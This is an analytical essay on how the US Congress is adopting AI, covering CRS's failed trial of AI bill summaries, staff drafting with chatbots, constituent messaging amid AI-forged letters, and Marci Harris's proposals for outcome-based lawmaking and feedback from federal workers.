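Summarising was on the approved list in 2023, but CRS has had poor results with it. CRS writes bill summaries for the public website Congress.gov, and the twelve analysts who do this are thousands of bills behind. On 25 June 2026 its director, Karen Donfried, told the Committee on House Administration that CRS had tested six AI models on about 1,000 bills. Staff reviewed 3,000 summaries and found that under 3 per cent met CRS's standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met* (2026) reports that percentage from the hearing. The excerpts in the committee's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service* mention the six unsuccessful models but not the percentage.

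The test was already old by then. FedScoop describes it as lasting two years, but First Branch Forecast's *Mix and Match* reports that Donfried's written testimony put it in the 2024 fiscal year, which ended that September. The newsletter adds that CRS used free versions of popular products, which the reports of the hearing don't name. The earlier date fits Bloomberg Law's *AI Models to Help Summarize Bills Being Developed in Congress*, which reported in March 2024 that CRS was developing five models to summarize bills. AI has improved so much since then that the 3 per cent figure can't be used to judge the models of late 2026. That figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many first drafts by human analysts would have passed the same review.

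The result does help clarify Harris's distinction. A staffer might use a rough AI summary to decide which of fifty bills to read, and an error would waste a little time. A CRS summary has to explain how a bill would change existing law, and readers treat it as authoritative. Both tasks are called summarizing, but people rely on the summaries very differently. Her distinction therefore works better as a rule about how people will rely on the output than as a list of approved tasks.

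Wilson (2026) had criticised CRS's caution three months before the hearing, in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch’s Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*. The acting Librarian of Congress had said that CRS couldn't risk a single hallucination. Wilson replied that no AI system can meet a standard of "100 percent accuracy or nothing", and that insisting on it would leave an expensive platform unused. She is right about internal work that an analyst will check, but less clearly right about a summary published under CRS's name.

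CRS now wants AI to help with tasks that support the writing, such as identifying bills that are about to reach the floor. It also planned to compare ChatGPT, Claude, Google's AI, Perplexity and Copilot during fiscal 2027, which began in October. Legis1, a congressional data service, says the comparison will last 12 months, by which time the companies will probably have replaced several of the models.

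### Drafting that already happens

A ban on AI drafting would probably fail, because staff already do it. One Republican aide told the Post he writes appropriations amendments with Copilot. In January 2026 the Republican Study Committee, a group of House conservatives, presented a budget plan prepared with its "Byrd Bot". The group built the tool to generate legislation that meets the Senate's Byrd Rule, which limits certain budget bills to provisions that affect the budget, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026). In South Dakota, where lawmakers have no full-time staff, state Senator Amber Hulse uses AI for almost everything, including writing legislation.

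Harris said of drafting in 2025 that "eventually we'll go there", through a very careful process, but that the technology was still some way off. She hasn't called for a ban, and she hasn't said publicly what result would convince her that the technology was ready. A fair test would give current models a set of past drafting requests and have experienced counsel mark the results alongside human drafts, without knowing which were which. They would also record how long each draft took to correct. Neither Politico's interviews nor the CRS trial measured this.

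Until somebody runs such a test, a staffer has good reason to use a chatbot anyway, because it saves an afternoon and any extra work falls on the Office of Legislative Counsel. Policy Sandbox would reduce that extra work only if staff found a memo as convenient as a finished-looking bill.

The office's lawyers have had less freedom to use AI than the people who send them drafts. Charlotte Lee, who helped design the Comparative Print Suite, told Politico that counsel can't use commercial AI and called this "a complete incongruency". The restriction may be loosening, because Burke's March testimony says a group of his staff is evaluating Copilot for work such as legal research. Wilson asked appropriators for $650,000, including $50,000 for the Office of Legislative Counsel, so that eight support bodies could each compare at least two AI products. She wanted lawyers and other subject experts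 to run the trials, since they would decide whether anyone used the tools afterwards.

Wilson's largest request was $1 million for a Congressional Capacity and Technology Office, or C-TECH. It would be an independent, nonpartisan House office, with six staff at first, that would train members' offices and committees and hold office hours. Wilson testified that staff in every session she had taught on Capitol Hill felt behind and were unsure what the rules allowed. The House's AI Center of Excellence had no dedicated staff or money, and when the House began its own training in February 2026, Microsoft delivered it. A neutral office could tell staff when Copilot is the wrong tool, which Microsoft has little reason to do.

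Wilson also sought $500,000 to speed up the House's security reviews of new technology, which can take more than a year even for low-risk products. Under her plan, tools that handle sensitive data about members or constituents would still get a full review. The money would help staff get current models sooner. It could also benefit companies that sell AI to legislatures, including Harris's POPVOX Inc.

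## How Congress should learn from constituents and from the results of its laws

Harris thinks Congress wastes two kinds of information it needs before anyone drafts a bill. Constituents send it millions of messages that staff can barely process, and the officials who run federal programmes seldom get to tell Congress which parts of a law obstruct them.

### Her case in 2019

In her June 2019 testimony, Harris told the Select Committee that "correspondence volume is not the problem; technology is." She argued that any other industry would be glad to hear from so many customers, even through form letters and scripted calls. The number of messages sent through outside advocacy services had more than tripled between 2016 and 2017, and she did not expect it to let up. Some groups run campaigns mainly to collect email addresses or donations. The decline of local news had turned people's attention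 to national fights.

Harris blamed the market for the poor software. Congress has only 541 members' offices to sell to, and their budgets are small. Changing systems is costly, the handful of vendors face little competition, and the interns and junior staff who suffer from bad software have almost no say in buying it.

Harris also worried about how a bad reply affects the person who receives it. Political scientists use the term "political efficacy" for people's sense that people like them can influence government, and they link it to trust and voting. Harris joked that nobody writes to Congress to say they feel "very moderate" about an issue. She wanted offices to ask for views regularly, so that they would hear from people in the middle as well as the angry and the frightened.

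She made five recommendations. Committee on House Administration's *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress* (2026), the record of a hearing on 17 December 2025, gives some idea of what became of three of them:

1. Put pressure on vendors. The House would survey offices twice a year, require a minimum satisfaction score and keep a shared record of complaints. Six years later Representative Stephanie Bice, the Oklahoma Republican who chairs the modernisation subcommittee, said the market still lacked the competition that usually produces innovation.
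2. Have CRS write one-page, nonpartisan fact sheets that offices could include in their replies. It is unclear whether CRS took this up.
3. Preserve the limits on franking, the privilege of sending official mail at public expense. These limits keep members from using official resources for campaign material or falsehoods, and Harris thought they would matter more once deepfakes arrived. Any response from Congress is equally unclear.
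4. Let offices submit casework to federal agencies digitally. The House is piloting Case Compass, which pools casework so that members can spot trends. This helps with oversight but doesn't send an agency anything.
5. Get better statistics from the House's electronic gateway for advocacy messages, such as common keywords. The gateway still operates, and House officials now want to combine data from more sources.

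Ken Ward, who runs the House Digital Service and once founded a company that sold mail software to Congress, explained at the hearing why competition is so weak. Under the House's contracts, each member's constituent data is kept in one vendor's system, where other vendors can't use it. His office proposes a "data lake", a secure store under House control that each member could open to several vendors. This is a better remedy than Harris's satisfaction scores, because an office that dislikes its vendor could try another product without moving all its data.

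New products would still need approval. *The Future of Constituent Engagement* (Wilson, 2025) called the approval process "a black box". In February 2025, POPVOX Foundation submitted a chatbot for new congressional staff, and by December the House had neither approved nor rejected it.

### When anyone can invent a constituent

Harris's 2019 argument assumed that a message, even a form letter, usually meant someone had cared enough to send it. Generative AI weakens that assumption. In the half of *Bots in Congress* on advocacy, Schuman and colleagues imagined a hostile government cloning the voices of campaign donors to telephone senators before a major vote. A lobbying campaign could also invent thousands of constituents and write a different letter from each, so staff could no longer recognise a mass mailing. Schuman and colleagues thought Congress might cope worse than federal agencies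 because it is decentralised and more exposed to public pressure.

A year later Harris returned to the problem with Wilson and Maya Kornberg, a researcher on Congress, in the Brennan Center's *Congress Must Keep Pace with AI* (2024). They quoted an advertisement for software that would let a lobbyist email a dozen congressional staffers "without ever touching your keyboard". They suggested that legislatures asking for comments online could use CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to tell people from software. But they conceded that AI already gets past many CAPTCHAs and that the puzzles may keep real constituents out.

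POPVOX's safeguard, a real name and address, is also weaker now, because a campaign can attach a real voter's details to a letter the voter has never seen. Harris's 2019 testimony contains a more promising idea, though she proposed it for another purpose. She wanted an organisation's members in a district to receive a notice when it claimed to speak for them, and a chance to correct the record. If the House sent a similar notice for individual messages, to an address it already held, it would catch many forgeries, but it would also have to keep a large list of constituents' addresses safe.

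Congressional offices can use AI to answer constituent mail. The Brennan Center essay describes a staffer who had to answer 500 to 2,000 letters a week from a state where she had never lived, and who often sent generic replies. AI could help her write better ones. But if AI also wrote the incoming letters, the exchange might involve almost no human thought on either side. Schuman and colleagues hoped that this absurdity would lead to "a healthy rethinking" and perhaps to "getting real people in a room together".

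This is a marked change from 2019, when Harris expected better technology to make a large volume of mail valuable. By 2023 she and her co-authors could imagine AI ending the old system, and they didn't seem to regret the prospect. Meeting in person has become harder too. Representative Norma Torres, a California Democrat, told the December hearing that security concerns now lead her to meet perhaps 120 people at a time, whereas a town hall could draw 400 to 600.

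### Who gets heard, and what to ask them

Americans send Congress more than 81 million communications a year, according to Beth Noveck, then New Jersey's chief AI strategist, in *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*. Her figure includes calls, tour requests and pleas for help, so it isn't comparable with the 28 million advocacy messages of 2017.

Even if every message were genuine, offices would hear from only a minority of constituents. In *The Future of Constituent Engagement* (2025), Michael Neblo, a political scientist at Ohio State University, reported a survey of 1,001 adults in which 22 per cent said they had contacted their member of Congress in the past year. He puts the true share nearer one in seven, because people exaggerate their civic activity. More than 40 per cent of those who hadn't made contact thought members didn't care about their concerns.

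Neblo's remedy is the deliberative town hall. Organisers invite a random sample of constituents to an online discussion with their member of Congress, survey them about two weeks later, and compare their answers with those of a control group. He testified that participants gain trust in their representative, and that organisers of the first round received more than 1,400 questions and did not have to remove any for being abusive. He also said that 94 per cent of participants found the forums very valuable for democracy. That figure is weaker evidence than the comparisons with a control group, because it leaves out everyone who declined the invitation and Neblo designs the forums himself.

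Inviting constituents at random suits Harris's aims well. It reaches the moderates who never write to Congress, and it makes fake constituents much less of a problem because the organisers choose whom to ask. An invited person could still pass the link to somebody else, as Neblo acknowledged, but a lobbying group can't flood the meeting.

Noveck would have offices ask people which clause of a bill affects their town, and how, because they may learn more from the answers than from general opinions. She suggested that a committee invite the public to propose questions for a hearing, with a reason and any evidence for each. AI would remove duplicates and group the rest, and the committee would decide which to use. Brazil's Senate already does much of this. It received 69,000 questions for 440 hearings in 2024, and Noveck reports that senators answered about 90 per cent. By contrast, residents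 of Madrid submitted more than 28,000 proposals to a city website in seven years, and the city enacted one.

Noveck's approach also gives forgers less to gain. They can make a position look popular by inventing a thousand letters, but sending the same question a thousand times doesn't make it more useful. Staff would still have to check the evidence, since it can be faked as easily as a constituent's identity.

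The witnesses disagreed about chatbots. Wilson said they were among the easiest improvements to make, and imagined one on a member's website that could explain how to replace a lost passport or record the opinion of someone too nervous to call. In Neblo's survey, only 21 per cent of respondents thought such a chatbot would be an effective way to engage, the lowest share for any of the eight methods he tested. He told the subcommittee that 80 per cent found chatbots unacceptable "for matters of substance", but that figure seems to include people who were neutral or unsure.

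The passport question is still a good use for a chatbot because the constituent only wants the right answer, whereas someone giving an opinion wants a person to consider it. In New Jersey, Noveck said, staff still answer the phone but use AI to look things up, which has helped cut call times from 40 minutes to three. Neblo, who describes AI as a "subsidy for human attention, not a substitute", would use the time saved for conversations with constituents.

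### What the people running a programme know

Harris uses "feedback loop" to mean a channel through which the people who carry out a law tell Congress what works and what needs to change. Her example on Rewiring the American Edge was the troubled launch of healthcare.gov. She did not name a clause in the law that caused the website's problems, so the example illustrates her point but is weaker as evidence for it.

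Congress writes a requirement, an agency turns it into rules and forms, and a team builds the service. Usually, the team discovers only in testing that people need something the law doesn't allow. Only Congress can change the law, but the people who found the problem generally aren't authorised to tell Congress about it. Harris said that "tech is often the easy part", and that it is harder to work out who has the power to change a requirement.

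The mass departures from the federal workforce in 2025 gave her organisation an unusual chance to hear from such people, because former employees can speak freely. POPVOX Foundation and four partner organisations launched Departure Dialogues on 2 September (Bravender, 2025, *Platform invites departing feds to send Congress advice*). Harris called it "a meaningful way to pass along what they've learned". Democracy Forward, a legal organisation among the partners, expected about 200,000 civil servants to leave at the end of that month alone. Participants recorded a video or filled in a questionnaire, and an AI tool called Talk to the City grouped their answers by theme.

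The project published its findings in spring 2026, drawing on 50 former employees. Nextgov's *Inside the effort to connect Congress with the feds enacting its policies* (2026) summarises its criticisms of the existing channels. Hearings are often performances, GAO's audits usually review past work, and agencies often treat the reports Congress demands as a formality. Agencies' legislative affairs offices tend to pass on the leadership's priorities but not the details of how programmes work.

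The former employees complained mainly that Congress keeps adding requirements and rarely removes any. Vikki Stein, who spent 30 years at the US Agency for International Development, said each reporting rule was reasonable in itself, but together they took staff away from checking whether programmes worked. Others said the Paperwork Reduction Act, a law from before the internet that is supposed to spare the public unnecessary forms, makes it harder for agencies to ask people whether a service is any good.

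Fifty volunteers can't show how common these problems are, and people who have just lost their jobs may have particular reasons to criticise. But Congress can act on this kind of evidence without a representative sample. If one former official says two laws require the same report in different formats, a staffer can check. A bigger weakness is that the project heard from people only after they had left. Its report recommends that committees hold listening sessions with mid-level experts and gather structured input whenever a programme comes up for renewal. That would help more, provided that serving officials could speak without risking their careers.

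### Writing a law around its outcome

Harris would go further and design laws so that Congress finds out whether they work. She sketched the idea on Rewiring the American Edge. An invented programme to prevent falls among older people shows how it might run:

1. Choose an outcome. Members of a committee agree that fewer people over 65 should end up in hospital after a fall.
2. Define the measure. They choose hospital admissions for falls per 1,000 older residents a year, and the health department settles which injuries count.
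3. Explore options. Staff use AI to compare possible policies and run scenarios. It suggests home repairs, exercise classes and reviews of medicines that cause dizziness.
4. Let states choose. Congress gives three states $20 million a year each, and each tries a different approach.
5. Standardise the data. Hospitals in all three states record falls in the same way.
6. Compare the results. Officials look for unusually good or bad figures, find out what lies behind them and tell the other states.
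7. Revise the law. Congress follows the figures as they come in and changes what isn't working.

After two years, the invented figures for the towns in the programme look like this:

| State | Approach | Admissions per 1,000 before | Admissions per 1,000 after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Home repairs | 30 | 27 | −10% |
| B | Exercise classes | 20 | 19 | −5% |
| C | Medicine reviews | 25 | 26 | +4% |

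State A is what Harris calls a good outlier. If its towns have a million older residents, they now have 3,000 fewer admissions a year, at a cost of about $6,700 per admission avoided. Congress might reasonably decide to pay for home repairs everywhere.

That could be a mistake. Suppose State A had a mild winter with little ice, and admissions also fell from 30 to 28 per 1,000 in similar towns that made no repairs. The repairs would account for a fall of only one admission per 1,000. The programme would have prevented 1,000 admissions instead of 3,000, at a cost of $20,000 for each one prevented.

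Harris said "let every implementation be its own experiment", but states that choose their own methods are not running a scientific experiment, because they also differ in weather, income, hospitals and much else. Standardised data doesn't remove those differences. State A could learn more by choosing at random which towns get repairs first and comparing them with the towns still waiting, much as Neblo uses a control group. Congress could write this into the law, though members whose towns had to wait might object.

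People have a reason to manipulate any measure that decides who gets money. Hospitals could keep patients under observation without formally admitting them, which would improve the figures without reducing falls. Harris said she would rather be denied a benefit instantly, and be able to start an appeal, than wait two years for a decision, but measuring speed carries a similar risk. An agency that Congress judged on speed alone could score well by denying claims quickly, and some people entitled to the money would never appeal. Congress would need several measures and independent auditors, yet the House keeps trying to cut GAO.

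Falls are also an easy case because everybody wants fewer of them. Harris imagines members choosing the outcome they campaigned on, such as health or economic growth, but members often campaign on opposing goals. One may want an immigration law to admit more workers and another to admit fewer. No measure can settle that disagreement, and the choice of measure may decide who wins. Lawmakers sometimes pass a bill because its wording is vague enough for both sides to support. Outcome-based lawmaking therefore seems best suited to programmes where lawmakers agree on the purpose but are unsure how to achieve it.

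Letting states differ also makes people's rights depend on where they live. An 80-year-old in State A gets a handrail, while her sister in State C gets an appointment to discuss her pills. Few people would object to that difference in a trial, but it would be much harder to defend for a pension or disability payment that someone needs to live on, so Congress would have to set a minimum that every state must provide.

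The last step may be the hardest, because Congress would have to amend the law when the results came in, and its slowness at passing laws is part of the problem Harris set out to solve. A fixed renewal date would at least force a decision. Congress could also let the agency make the changes, but that would give more power to the executive branch. The podcast's host told Harris that her scheme sounded "really ambiguous" and asked about guardrails, but the conversation soon turned to Policy Sandbox, her tool for planning a bill, and she left these choices open.

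### Software that keeps watch

Somebody also has to read the data. Early supporters of open government thought citizens would become watchdogs once the data was public. Harris shared some of that optimism, but she told the podcast that "people have lives", that there are fewer journalists to study the figures and that watchdog organizations are losing money. She now hopes AI systems, which she calls "civic agents", "watchdog agents" and "oversight agents", will do the monitoring so that people don't have to do it in their free time.

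In the falls programme, an oversight agent could check each state's monthly figures and detect that admissions had dropped while observation stays had risen by almost the same amount. That would be a useful warning of possible manipulation, but a staffer would still have to decide whether it was right, and a committee would have to care. Citizens and lobbyists could also run such agents, and each group could set them to look for evidence that helped its case. Congress might then receive a new flood of messages, with charts to support them.

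### The argument of *Reconstitution*

According to the publisher's description, Harris's forthcoming book places these ideas in a broader argument about American democracy, which it presents as a system built for the 18th century that is straining under artificial intelligence, biotechnology and global networks. The book calls for reinventing that system instead of restoring it, and describes the present as a possible "Third Founding", when Americans could re-examine how they govern themselves as boldly as the Founders did. The first founding produced the Constitution. Historians often use "second founding" for the amendments after the Civil War that abolished slavery and promised equal protection of the laws.

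The description also says that democratic legitimacy depends on implementation as well as ideals. This connects the book to Harris's work on feedback loops, because people judge a government partly by whether its programmes reach them. The claim is sensible, although a government can run its programmes well and still be undemocratic.

"Third Founding" sounds much bigger than the reforms she has publicly described so far. Congress could pass ordinary laws, or in some cases just change how committees work, to collect better data, listen to the people who run programmes and let states test different methods. Any part of her blueprint that required a constitutional amendment would be much harder to enact, because an amendment normally needs approval from two-thirds of both chambers and then three-quarters of the states.
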